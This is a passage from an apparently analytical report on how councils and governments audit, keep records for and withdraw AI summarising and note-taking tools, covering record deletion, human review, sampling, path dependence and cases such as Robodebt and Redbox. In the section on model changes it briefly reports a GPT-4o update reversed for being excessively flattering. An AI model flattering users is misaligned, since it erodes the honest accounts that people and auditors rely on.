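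The council trained 1,100 people and let them choose whether to use the tool. About 300 use it regularly, so an auditor could still compare their notes with those of colleagues who write their own. But because people chose whether to use the tool, the two groups may differ in experience or workload. The group writing their own notes will also shrink as more people take up the tool.

Published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can't easily fill the gap. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model to help assess 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks, organised into whole processes, with results for cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all their criteria. A note-taking tool is simpler than an agent and might be easier to test, but an office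 would still need examples of good notes from its own kind of work.

Many offices don't have a collection of questions that staff answered well. Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the British government on responsible AI, reported in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that the outputs of language models are hard to test, especially without such a collection. An office can build one most easily while people still do the work by hand.

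Without a comparison sample, an auditor may be able to prove that the widow's note is wrong, but not that a social worker with a notebook would have done better. The council has the same difficulty showing that the tool has improved its records.

### Offices delete the source record

The widow's recording is the only complete account of what she said, and councils don't keep such recordings for long. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an entry in the government's algorithm register, states that adult social care staff use the tool daily and that the supplier, Beam, deletes recordings, transcripts and draft summaries within 120 days. Dumfries and Galloway has its transcripts deleted within 90 days. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy and Magic Notes* sets a limit of 30 days, and Bristol City Council's *Assessment recording summary* tells residents that the recording is deleted "once the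 notes are made". If the widow complains in June, when her daughter leaves, any of these four councils would have only the final note.

Councils have good reason to delete recordings. Newcastle says its recordings may cover health, sexual orientation and criminal offences. Data protection law discourages public bodies from keeping such material longer than they need it, and a large archive of private conversations would also attract thieves.

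The recording can lose its connection to the note even before anyone deletes it. In Dumfries and Galloway, Magic Notes can't write to the case files, so staff copy the text across. Morgan said he would refuse to use the tool if it could write to them directly, because a person has to take responsibility for the record. Copying the text gives staff a chance to check the note, but it interrupts the audit trail unless they also save the draft or a link to the recording.

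Archive rules leave room for this kind of deletion. In August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. An employee's log of prompts and results is probably a personal file if she keeps it only for her own convenience, and some products let her switch the log off. If an agency relies on AI material in a decision, the archive counts that as a reason to treat the material as a federal record. But a federal record can also be an intermediary one, so the agency may still be allowed to destroy it. The guidance could affect a lot of work, because the federal government's AI purchasing deals had more than 3.4 million users in May, according to FedScoop's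 *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

Australia's advice is stricter where more is at stake. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* allows agencies to discard the draft transcript of a routine meeting once they have accepted the minutes, and generally doesn't require them to keep prompts. But they must keep AI outputs that support a decision if those outputs contributed significantly to the final record. If they can't keep the prompts they need as evidence, they may have to reconsider using AI for the task. Under this advice, an agency should probably keep the draft of the widow's note. An earlier version of the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* went further and told public authorities to document all their interactions with generative AI,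 including prompts.

Deletion also limits what the public can find out. According to *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, people can request AI prompts and outputs that a public authority holds. The ICO itself uses Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as analysing consultation responses. Its privacy notice, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, sets deletion at 21 days for meeting recordings and transcripts and seven days for prompts and responses, so a request for prompts made a fortnight after they were written will be too late.

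Once the recording is gone, an auditor can't tell whether the note accurately records the conversation. The widow may remember mentioning the move and the social worker may not, but neither can prove what was said.

### The model changes or disappears

An auditor may also want to rerun a tool to see whether it repeats a mistake. Most offices use hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier decides how long each version stays available.

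Consult was using GPT-4o in 2025, and the asylum tools use it too, according to Open Rights Group. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, then reversed the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it available at the time to developers, whose software connects to it directly, as government tools normally do. A department that relies on this connection can rerun old cases only for as long as the supplier maintains it.

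Developers can often select a dated version of a model, and recording the date makes a rerun more meaningful. Newcastle's entry in the register identifies the model that writes its summaries only as "OpenAI large language model". An auditor wouldn't know which version to ask for, even if the supplier still offered it.

The auditor would also need to know Magic Notes' settings. Morgan explained that the tool writes notes from templates. Notes made with the template for general meetings may include talk about the weather and the football, while the template for formal supervision leaves it out. He also said that the tool adapts to a worker's style if she rewrites notes inside it. The daughter's move might therefore be missing because of the model, the template or the worker's earlier edits.

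Losing the model matters less if the recording survives, because an auditor can compare it with the note to find what was left out. But some tests, such as Rickman's test for gender bias in summaries of care notes, require a working model. An auditor who runs that test on the current model learns little about the one that wrote last year's notes.

### AI text becomes a source

After the social worker approves the widow's note, it becomes part of her official file. Next year's assessor reads the file before visiting, and a manager may quote it in a report. If the council buys another tool to summarise long files, that tool will use the note too. Several documents may then state that the daughter helps every morning, and the claim will look well supported even though they all depend on one faulty note.

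A fabrication can spread in the same way. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the CELCIS webinar about a record in which AI had invented signs of suicidal thoughts. The social worker removed the passage before the record reached the council's system. If she had missed it, a later reader would have had no way to discover that it was false, and good reason to take it seriously.

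When members of an ethics committee at Essex County Council saw a figure of 4% for inaccuracy, they feared that staff would put wrong notes into the case system and later base decisions on them. The council replied that people make mistakes too, and that it encourages social workers to check the transcript. Newcastle cites the supplier's figure of 98% for transcription accuracy. If that refers to words, an hour's conversation of about 9,000 words would contain about 180 wrong ones. Most would probably be harmless, but one could be the name of a drug. Transcription accuracy also doesn't measure what the summary leaves out.

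Long before AI, officials treated texts made from a source as if they were the source. Kate Haworth, who studies police interviews, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the police prepare a written record of each taped interview for the prosecution's file. In criminal trials, the court usually starts from this record, and people read it aloud instead of playing the tape. But the defence can at least ask for the recording if it disputes the wording.

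Later readers may also be unable to tell which parts of a file AI wrote. The National Archives of Australia advises agencies to label AI content as unconfirmed if they file it without human review. That label wouldn't apply to a note someone skimmed for two minutes. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that records are personal to the family and don't look AI-written. This should produce better notes but will also make AI text harder to recognise. An auditor who finds the same fact in five documents then can't tell whether five people observed it or a tool wrote it once.

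### Human review becomes a formality

Councils and suppliers rely on the social worker to catch these errors. Newcastle requires staff to review the transcript and correct any omissions before they paste a note into the case system. But in 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, Bruff and his colleagues found that people had very different ideas of what a review involved. Some went through every line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes. Nobody reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' work.

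Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, the same amount as Gomes's colleagues in Brasília. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The experiment shows that trained professionals can miss errors in the tool's advice, but not whether the tool helps doctors overall, because no group worked without AI.

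Experiments with officials are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national childcare benefits scandal involving a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more cautious. The studies also used predictions, and an official can question a prediction more easily than she can notice a missing sentence.

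Reviewers do catch errors in real work. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from American healthcare staff who used AI to write clinical notes. They found reports of errors that could endanger patients, the most significant being about medication and treatment. The British social workers caught garbled names as well as the invented suicidal thoughts. But feedback can't show how many errors people missed. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement.

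Social workers also have an advantage over many reviewers because they were present at the conversation. The social worker may remember the daughter's move if she checks the widow's note that afternoon. A manager who approves the care plan three weeks later has only the note to rely on.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He argued that requiring oversight can even do harm, because it makes flawed tools seem acceptable and shifts the blame for their mistakes to front-line staff. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The social worker who removed the invented suicidal thoughts shows that review can be valuable, but a council can't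 tell from one caught error how many its staff miss, so it still needs the evidence Green called for.

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment that helps explain why a promise of review is so persuasive. Carers in England read about an assessment in which a social worker took notes by hand, used AI and checked the summary, or used AI with no mention of a check. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when the description mentioned no check. With a check, AI scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and lower on privacy. Participants who read about a check learned only that it had happened, so their trust didn't depend on how carefully the social worker had done it.

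Auditors face a similar problem, because the social worker's approval shows that she accepted the note about the widow, but not that she compared it with the transcript. Even if the system records edits, an unedited note may have been accurate, or she may not have read it.

### How many cases does an auditor need to check?

Offices that stop reviewing everything can still check a sample, as the Home Office did with 203 asylum summaries. Specialists failed 45 of them at the first review, or about 22%. If they had chosen the summaries at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be about

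2 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 203) ≈ 0.06

The true failure rate would then probably lie between 16% and 28%, which is precise enough to show that failures are common. The total number of summaries has little effect on this range as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 203 checks can be informative even if they cover only 0.3% of cases.

Comparing groups takes many more checks. Suppose the tool fails for 15% of applicants who gave their interview in English and 25% of those who used an interpreter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need to check about 250 cases in each group. If one group made up a twentieth of all cases, a simple random sample would need about 5,000 cases to include 250 from that group. The auditor could instead select extra cases from the smaller group, but only if the office had recorded who belonged to it.

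Rare faults are even harder to detect. Suppose a fault affects one case in 1,000, or about 70 people in an office that handles 70,000 cases. The chance that n random checks all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 82% for 203 checks. The auditor would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The result also depends heavily on what the checkers count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial tools that write clinical notes, using the same 142 consultations for each. AI identified possible errors, and two models from different families then tried to refute them. Changing only the instructions for this review raised the share of possible errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. When the two models worked separately with the same strict instructions, one flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and the other 54.8%.

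Human checkers might vary less, although people who code consultation responses often disagree too. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise failure rate under whatever standard the checkers apply. If an office changes its standard between two audits, as the Home Office did after its pilot, the auditor can't tell how much of any change in the failure rate is real. Even a well-designed sample is of little use if the office has deleted the recordings or transcripts that the checkers need.

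### Do people leave better records than software?

Many of these problems existed before AI. An official who files a consultation response under "travel" seldom writes down why, and she may not remember a month later. In *AI note taking*, published by the British Association of Social Workers, a practitioner recalls leaving visits with a "half-legible notebook" and lying in bed trying to remember details. Morgan admitted that his own notes had become shorter and less informative as he gained experience and had less time.

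AI can leave a fuller record than this. Morgan believes that people who ask to see their childhood files will find more detail in notes written with the tool, and staff can search a transcript for someone's exact words while it exists. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues tried an AI note-taker with four South Korean social workers for two weeks. The social workers reported that it captured information they had missed during interviews. The trial was tiny and relied on their own reports, but a recorder can clearly keep things that a tired person doesn't write down. Parker accepts that these tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's.

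Software can also record the draft, the instructions and every edit, which few people would do by hand. The table shows what difference this could make if the widow complained a year after the visit.

| What the widow wants to know | Handwritten notes | AI note, with the recording and draft deleted | AI note, with the recording, draft and edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she mention that her daughter was moving? | Only if the social worker wrote it down or remembers | Only if the note includes it or the social worker remembers | Yes, the recording shows it |
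| Who left it out? | The social worker | Impossible to tell whether it was the tool or the social worker | The draft and edits show whether it was the tool or the social worker |
| Do other people's notes have similar gaps? | Hard to find out without recordings | Hard to find out without recordings | An auditor can check a sample |

After the recording and draft are deleted, the AI note may still contain more detail than a handwritten one, but it is harder to tell who was responsible for anything missing from it. If a social worker wrote the note herself, a complaints panel can at least ask her about the omission, although her explanation may be mistaken or self-serving.

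A log has limits too. Consult's model generates a reason for each label in the same way as any other text, so the reason may not describe what produced the label. An auditor can test the reason against the response, as she could with an official's explanation, but she can't take it as a record of how the model worked.

Software leaves better records than work on paper when an office switches on logging, keeps the log and the source for as long as someone can challenge the result, links them to the final document and lets an independent person see them. DWP's consultation met part of this standard. The system had saved Consult's labels and the reviewers' changes, so the Incubator could count how many labels people had added and removed. Officials coding on paper would probably not have left such a record. But outsiders still had to rely on the Incubator's account of the record.

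Councils that use Magic Notes have similar material for only a short time. In Newcastle, an auditor could compare the widow's recording with the transcript, the draft and the final note within a few weeks of the visit. By June, when the widow had lost her daughter's help, only the note would be left.

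## Why is a routine system hard to correct or withdraw?

An office may keep a tool even after learning of a serious fault, because going back would now cost more than it would have during the trial. This is the central prediction of path dependence theory. Scholars have argued since the 1980s about how often this happens and how much harm it does.

### Path dependence and its critics

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the basic mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It depends on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose councils choose, one after another, between two tools for summarising letters, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. A council that prefers B gives it 10 points and A only 6. But every council already using a tool adds a point to it, because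 there are more colleagues to ask for advice and more trained people to hire. This council will choose A if

6 + users of A > 10 + users of B

or in other words, once A is more than four users ahead. From then on every council chooses A, including those that would have preferred B. Which tool wins depends on the order in which the first few councils happened to choose, and Arthur showed that the winner can be the one that serves everybody worse in the long run.

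Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives a famous example of a keyboard layout that was hard to replace. Typists learned QWERTY because employers had it, and employers bought it because typists knew it. Hardly anyone switched to a later layout, Dvorak, though David believed it was faster and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

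The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He argued that each step along a path makes it harder to leave compared with staying. He expected the effect to be stronger in politics than in markets, because a government office rarely has a competitor that could take over its work by doing it better, its results are hard to measure, and politicians seldom plan far beyond the next election.

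Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the example and the theory. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they reported that the Navy study was poorly designed and that August Dvorak, who had patented the rival keyboard, may have been involved in it. A government experiment in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining typists. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) they argued that an arrangement that starts by accident can still be perfectly good, and that one that looks foolish in hindsight may have been sensible given what people knew at the time. They saw a real failure only where people did not adopt a better option that they could have known about and that would have been worth switching to.

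A council may have used the same tool for ten years simply because the tool is good. An auditor could check what councils choose when they adopt a tool for the first time. If most pick a different one, the older users may be stuck. She could also check how the council responded when it found a fault. The council had a good reason to keep the tool if it tested human readers and found them worse, but keeping it because no trained readers were left is a better example of path dependence. Both tests need records that offices often don't have, such as a comparison sample or a note of why managers kept the tool.

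### What makes it expensive to go back

Suppose eight council staff read complaints about home care. A tool starts summarising the complaints, and after a successful trial the council moves the staff to other jobs. Two years later, someone finds that the summaries often leave out visits that carers missed.

During the trial, the manager could have dealt with this by cancelling the licence. Now the council has spent the money that paid the readers on something else, perhaps children's services, and she has to persuade another department to give up funding. That department may have nothing to do with home care, but it has a strong interest in keeping the tool.

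She also needs people who can do the work. Some of the eight will have left, and newer staff may never have read a long complaint in full. Offices can slow this loss of skill. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reported that Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summarising in its latest local plan consultation. About 5% did, and staff analysed their responses by hand. The opt-out was a data protection measure, but it also keeps some planners in practice. But the responses are a poor comparison sample, because people who refuse AI may write about different things.

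Sometimes officials keep the skill because the work still requires it. When the science and technology department used Consult's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials still had to read all of them to write the full report, according to *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's page of evaluations and blog posts. Officials are less likely to read every response when there are 50,000.

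Dependence on the supplier also makes the system hard to withdraw. The council's templates and training materials fit one product, and its old summaries may be hard to export. If the supplier doubles the price, the council may pay rather than start again. Open-source code helps only if the council has engineers who can run it.

Other parts of the council may also depend on the tool's output. Suppose the contracts team pays care companies a bonus if the tool files few complaints against them. If people start reading complaints again, they will probably find more missed visits, and companies will lose bonuses without having changed anything. The contracts team and the companies may therefore resist a correction. Some new laws also exempt systems already in use, at least for a time, which gives an office another reason to keep its old system.

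### Longer complaints

The workload can also grow beyond what the old staff could have handled. In 2026 the Guardian reported that British public bodies were receiving more and longer complaints that seemed to be written with AI. According to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, a summary of that article, Deborah Evans, the head of Lawyers in Local Government, said that complaints used to average about two pages and that most were now ten times longer. The longest she knew of ran to about 200 pages.

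Evans was giving her own assessment, and the official figures vary widely. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reported 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, up 33%, the steepest rise in a decade. The local radio station Keep 106 reported that Dorset Council received 2,400, compared with fewer than 800 five years earlier, and that one officer spent all their time entering them into the council's system. But Transport for London's record number of information requests was only 5% above its previous peak. The MJ, a local government magazine, reported similar rises of 6% in Telford and Wrekin and 7% in Merton.

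Nobody knows how much of this AI has caused, since people also complain more when services get worse. In *Generative complaints*, the journalist Martin Rosenbaum looked at three years of figures from about a dozen complaints bodies, none of which seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

The best evidence comes from *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which used language models, with human checks, to look for surges in demand in 12 countries. Of 2,288 candidate cases, the researchers kept only the 84 that officials or a reputable source had attributed to AI. In some German social courts, for example, caseloads rose by 55% in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The researchers stress that their method can't prove AI caused the surges or measure its effect. Demand for some of the services had started rising before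 ChatGPT came out.

Governments responded to 21 of the 84 surges by introducing AI tools of their own, mostly for a single step in the process. Some British councils are considering using AI to summarise long letters and draft replies, according to UA.News. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*, based on the same Guardian article, says some councils already do. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins reports that public bodies are using AI to sort complaints.

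An office may not have the budget to meet demand with more staff, but it can also limit access. "You can't throw more humans at it", a digital adviser told The MJ. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from the British civic technology charity mySociety, warns that overwhelmed services may slow down, collapse or start rationing access. Ombudsmen are already limiting the length of complaints. In 14 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments made submissions harder, for instance by blocking certain internet addresses in Japan.

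Page limits are quick to introduce and have worked in the past, but they can also shut out people with a good case and little help. A resident whose mother has missed 40 care visits may need more than two pages. If the council accepts her 20 pages and uses a tool to summarise them, she can say everything she wants, but far more can be left out of the summary. And once the council has adjusted its staffing to the tool, it can't easily return to reading every page.

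### When would an office withdraw the tool?

The home care example can be put into numbers, all of them invented. A simple rule would be for the council to withdraw its tool only if

expected yearly harm > yearly savings + cost of rebuilding capacity

The tool replaces eight readers who cost £40,000 each, and its licence costs £20,000, so the council saves £300,000 a year. Two of the former readers leave the council each year. Replacing one costs £25,000, including the months when the new reader is slow. After four years nobody is left to teach new readers, so if the council withdrew the tool, it would have to spend another £100,000 on outside trainers and a new manual.

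| Years after the trial | Former readers who have left | Yearly savings | Cost of rebuilding | Harm that would justify withdrawal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | £300,000 | £0 | More than £300,000 |
| 1 | 2 | £300,000 | £50,000 | More than £350,000 |
| 2 | 4 | £300,000 | £100,000 | More than £400,000 |
| 3 | 6 | £300,000 | £150,000 | More than £450,000 |
| 4 | 8 | £300,000 | £300,000 | More than £600,000 |

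Suppose the missing visits cause £380,000 of harm a year. If the council finds out within a year of the trial, it withdraws the tool. If it finds out a year later, it keeps the tool. This is path dependence, because the fault is the same in both cases and only the time of discovery differs. If the harm were only £250,000, the council would keep the tool in every row, and Liebowitz and Margolis would be right that it lasted because it was worth having.

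However, the rule is short-sighted, because the council pays for rebuilding once, while the harm and the savings recur every year. Withdrawing the tool after four years would leave people better off by £80,000 a year, so the benefit would exceed the £300,000 rebuilding cost just under four years later. A council that planned ten years ahead would withdraw the tool, but one that has to balance its budget every March probably wouldn't, which is close to Pierson's point about politicians' short horizons.

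If the number of complaints doubles, the savings and the harm double too, and the council needs 16 new readers instead of eight. Rebuilding costs £500,000. The case for withdrawal is then weaker under the yearly rule, because the £760,000 of harm falls further short of the £1.1 million needed. It is slightly stronger over a longer period, since the council would recover its money in about three years. But a manager who struggled to get funding for eight posts is unlikely to get it for 16.

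The example also assumes that the council counts all the harm. Most of it falls on residents who go without care, and the council may notice only the compensation it pays. If that comes to £95,000 a year, the council will keep the tool from the first day, even before exit costs rise. An auditor should therefore be careful about attributing a bad system's survival to path dependence. The council also can't apply the rule unless it has some idea of how much the summaries leave out.

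### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon

None of the best-known failures of government software involved a language model, but they show how long a correction can take.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lived on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no job. The government could demand money back unless she could prove otherwise.

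The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. Officials then pursued many parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay entire years of benefit, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British post offices, showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the people who ran the branches cover the shortfalls or prosecuted them for theft and false accounting.

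| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Government lawyers doubted the method's legality in 2014, before the scheme began | An internal legal memo and the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents in 2017 | Branch managers reported unexplained shortfalls from about 2000 |
| End of the harmful use | 2019 | Risk model ended in 2020 | Prosecutions based on Horizon had stopped by 2015, but branches still used the system in 2025 |
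| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 26,000 | More than 900 convicted |
| What forced the correction | Court cases brought by people who disputed the debts claimed from them | Lawyers, journalists, the ombudsman and a parliamentary inquiry | A lawsuit by 555 claimants, and later a television drama |

The counts measure different things. The Robodebt figure comes from the Federal Court of Australia, which approved a settlement for the victims in 2021. The Dutch figure comes from *Lessons Learned?* (Yavuz, 2026), a master's thesis that attributes the wrong labels mainly to the algorithm. This overstates the algorithm's role, since the harsh repayment demands came from the law and from officials, and the courts upheld them until 2019. The Horizon figure leaves out thousands of people who were not convicted but repaid shortfalls that didn't exist or lost their businesses.

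Robodebt fits the argument about budgets, because the Australian government was counting on savings of well over A$1 billion when it announced the scheme in 2015. But stopping it did not require much rebuilding. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) dates the scheme from 2016 to 2019. The government gave up the method within weeks of its most senior legal adviser telling it that the method was probably unlawful. A tribunal member had reached the same conclusion in 2017, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and his decision was not published. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt in 2023 described officials who avoided unwelcome legal advice. Their conduct explains the delay better than any technical difficulty in ending the scheme.

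Horizon is better evidence that systems become harder to withdraw over time. Thousands of branches depended on it every day, and the Post Office kept extending Fujitsu's contract because a replacement was late. The sceptics still have a point, because the High Court judge who condemned the earlier versions of Horizon in 2019 considered the latest one much more reliable, so it may have been sensible to keep using that version while building another. But it was not sensible to keep defending the old convictions, which the Post Office could have stopped doing without changing any software.

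English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. A person who suspects that an AI summary left out part of her complaint faces a similar burden of proof if the office won't show her the summary.

Errors in AI summaries may be harder to correct than Robodebt's, partly because an omission is harder to notice than a demand for money. Robodebt also applied the same formula to everyone, so a single court case could undermine hundreds of thousands of debts. A language model may omit a missed visit from one summary and include it in the next, so proving one error does little to show that other summaries are wrong.

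Fixing a system does not correct the decisions it has already influenced. In 2020 Australia announced that it would refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts, which it could do because it had a record of each debt's amount and how it was calculated. A council that fixed its summarising tool would still have years of old summaries in its files. To find out which decisions to change, it would have to reread the original complaints, which it may no longer have.

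Officials don't have to accept an AI summary, however. An official who doubts one can read the complaint itself, if the office still gives her time to do so. By contrast, someone accused of owing money to the Post Office had to persuade an organisation that trusted its computer.

### Governments do cancel systems

The three scandals are famous because they went on for so long. Redden and colleagues looked instead for cases where a government system for automating or supporting decisions had been paused or cancelled. They found 61 by searching official documents and press reports and asking experts in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

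| When the system was stopped | Number |
|---|---:|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After governments had put it into use | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

The 31 cancellations after implementation are good evidence that routine systems can be removed. Some of these systems had run for years. Los Angeles police used the crime prediction software PredPol from 2009 to 2020, and several British councils used automated checks on benefit claims between 2013 and 2020. Michigan stopped automated fraud assessments after two years.

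The most common reason for cancelling a system was concern inside government about whether it worked, which contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Civil society groups contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Most cases had more than one cause. Of the 31 systems that were already in use, 18 were cancelled after a government review or a legal challenge was involved. The other 13 were cancelled without either, so officials do sometimes stop a system that doesn't work even when no court or official review pushes them to.

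But a list of cancelled systems can't show how many bad ones stayed in use. Redden and colleagues point out that governments kept no registers that would show this. The researchers finished collecting examples in 2020, before offices used language models for everyday writing. More than half of the cancellations were in policing and justice, including 16 decisions about facial recognition. A police force that gives up a crime forecast still has officers who know how to plan patrols, whereas the council in the home care example has no readers left.

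Suppliers can also end a system. In three of the 61 cases, a company's decision to stop offering its product played a part. In one of these, Clearview AI stopped selling facial recognition in Canada. An office that depends on a supplier may therefore have to stop using a system at a time it did not choose, which is another reason to keep some capacity to do the work manually.

A more recent example of withdrawal is New York's MyCity chatbot, which had given business owners wrong advice about employment law. Journalists reported its mistakes in March 2024, but the city kept it running. Early in 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and announced that he would close it. He had not launched the chatbot, so his reputation did not depend on it. The city also had little to rebuild, because the rules were already on its website and people were still writing them.

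### The end of Redbox

The British government has also dropped several AI tools that worked. Redbox, built by the Incubator for AI, summarised documents and drafted briefings for civil servants. Before Redbox, officials had no language model they could use for documents up to the required level of sensitivity, according to DSIT's entry in the algorithm register, *Redbox*. At its peak, 5,330 officials used the tool.

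In October 2025 the UK government announced it would stop developing Redbox. Technology companies had begun offering secure language models inside software departments already had, such as Microsoft Copilot, often under existing contracts. The following spring the digital government minister, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee that Redbox was one of several internal pilots his department had closed. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the others included Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, and Caddy, a chatbot for people who advise the public. Murray said that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them. The department kept Consult and Extract, which digitises old planning documents, because it expected them to do more for the public.

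The closure of Redbox fits what Liebowitz and Margolis would expect if a government kept tools for their value and dropped them when something better came along. Daily use by a thousand officials doesn't make a tool permanent. But Redbox was unusually easy to leave, because its users could move to Copilot and carry on much as before. The government changed its supplier without having to bring back the old way of working, so the closure is weak evidence of how hard it would be to give up AI summaries altogether. It may even have made departments more dependent on Microsoft, since they no longer have a central alternative.

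The Dutch case is also a reason not to read too much into a single cancellation. Yavuz cites a study by the research organisation TNO, which found that the number of AI applications in Dutch public bodies had risen by 254% since 2019, even though the tax authority had dropped its risk model during that time.

A version of Redbox also remained in use after the Incubator retired the original in December 2025, because the Department for Business and Trade had adapted the open-source code for its own staff. According to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), two years of changes had turned this version into a different product, which the department renamed DBT Assist. It now includes a tool that checks advice before it goes to ministers and another that extracts information about companies from internal databases.

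The department avoided a forced move to a commercial product because it had the code and people who could develop it. The same investment will make DBT Assist harder to give up than the original Redbox, since Copilot would not automatically replace the specialised tools. An auditor would also have to know about the change of name, because the central government's announcements record the end of Redbox, while the version still in use is called DBT Assist.

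## Do registers, laws and public auditors reach routine uses?

An auditor could learn from an up-to-date public register that Redbox survives as DBT Assist. Governments have set up such registers, passed laws on AI and sent in state auditors. How far these measures reach routine tools depends on whether they cover software that prepares material for officials, not just software that makes decisions, and whether they cover systems already in use as well as new ones.

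Tools that summarise asylum interviews and tools that sort consultation responses make good test cases. The asylum tools affect a decision about one person, while the consultation tools affect a policy, and most rules treat the two very differently.

### The European Union's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, in areas such as recruitment, education, policing and migration. One entry covers AI that helps public authorities examine asylum applications, including by assessing whether evidence is reliable. The Act does not bind the Home Office, because Britain has left the EU. But if an asylum office in Lisbon bought a similar summariser, the tool would appear to qualify even if a caseworker made every decision.

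High-risk status would give an auditor in Lisbon a good deal to examine. Under the AI Act's current text, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider (usually the developer) must test the system before release against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. It must also review the system's risks regularly while the system is in use. The asylum office would have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and, unlike the Home Office, tell applicants that it uses AI on their claims.

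Sorting consultation responses is not on the list. Some of the Act's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026 according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), could still apply to a consultation report. They require public bodies to disclose when AI has written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that reviews the AI's draft and takes editorial responsibility for it can therefore publish its consultation report without mentioning AI. Canada's industry department disclosed more than this rule would have required when it named its models.

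### When is a tool merely preparatory?

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system on the high-risk list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The exception can apply to systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, spot patterns in past decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

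The Lisbon office's supplier could argue that a summary only prepares the caseworker's assessment. The Act's preamble supports this argument, because its examples of preparatory work include indexing, searching and processing text. But those examples rest on the assumption that such work has very little effect on the assessment that follows, and a summary that leaves out a second police search can affect it greatly.

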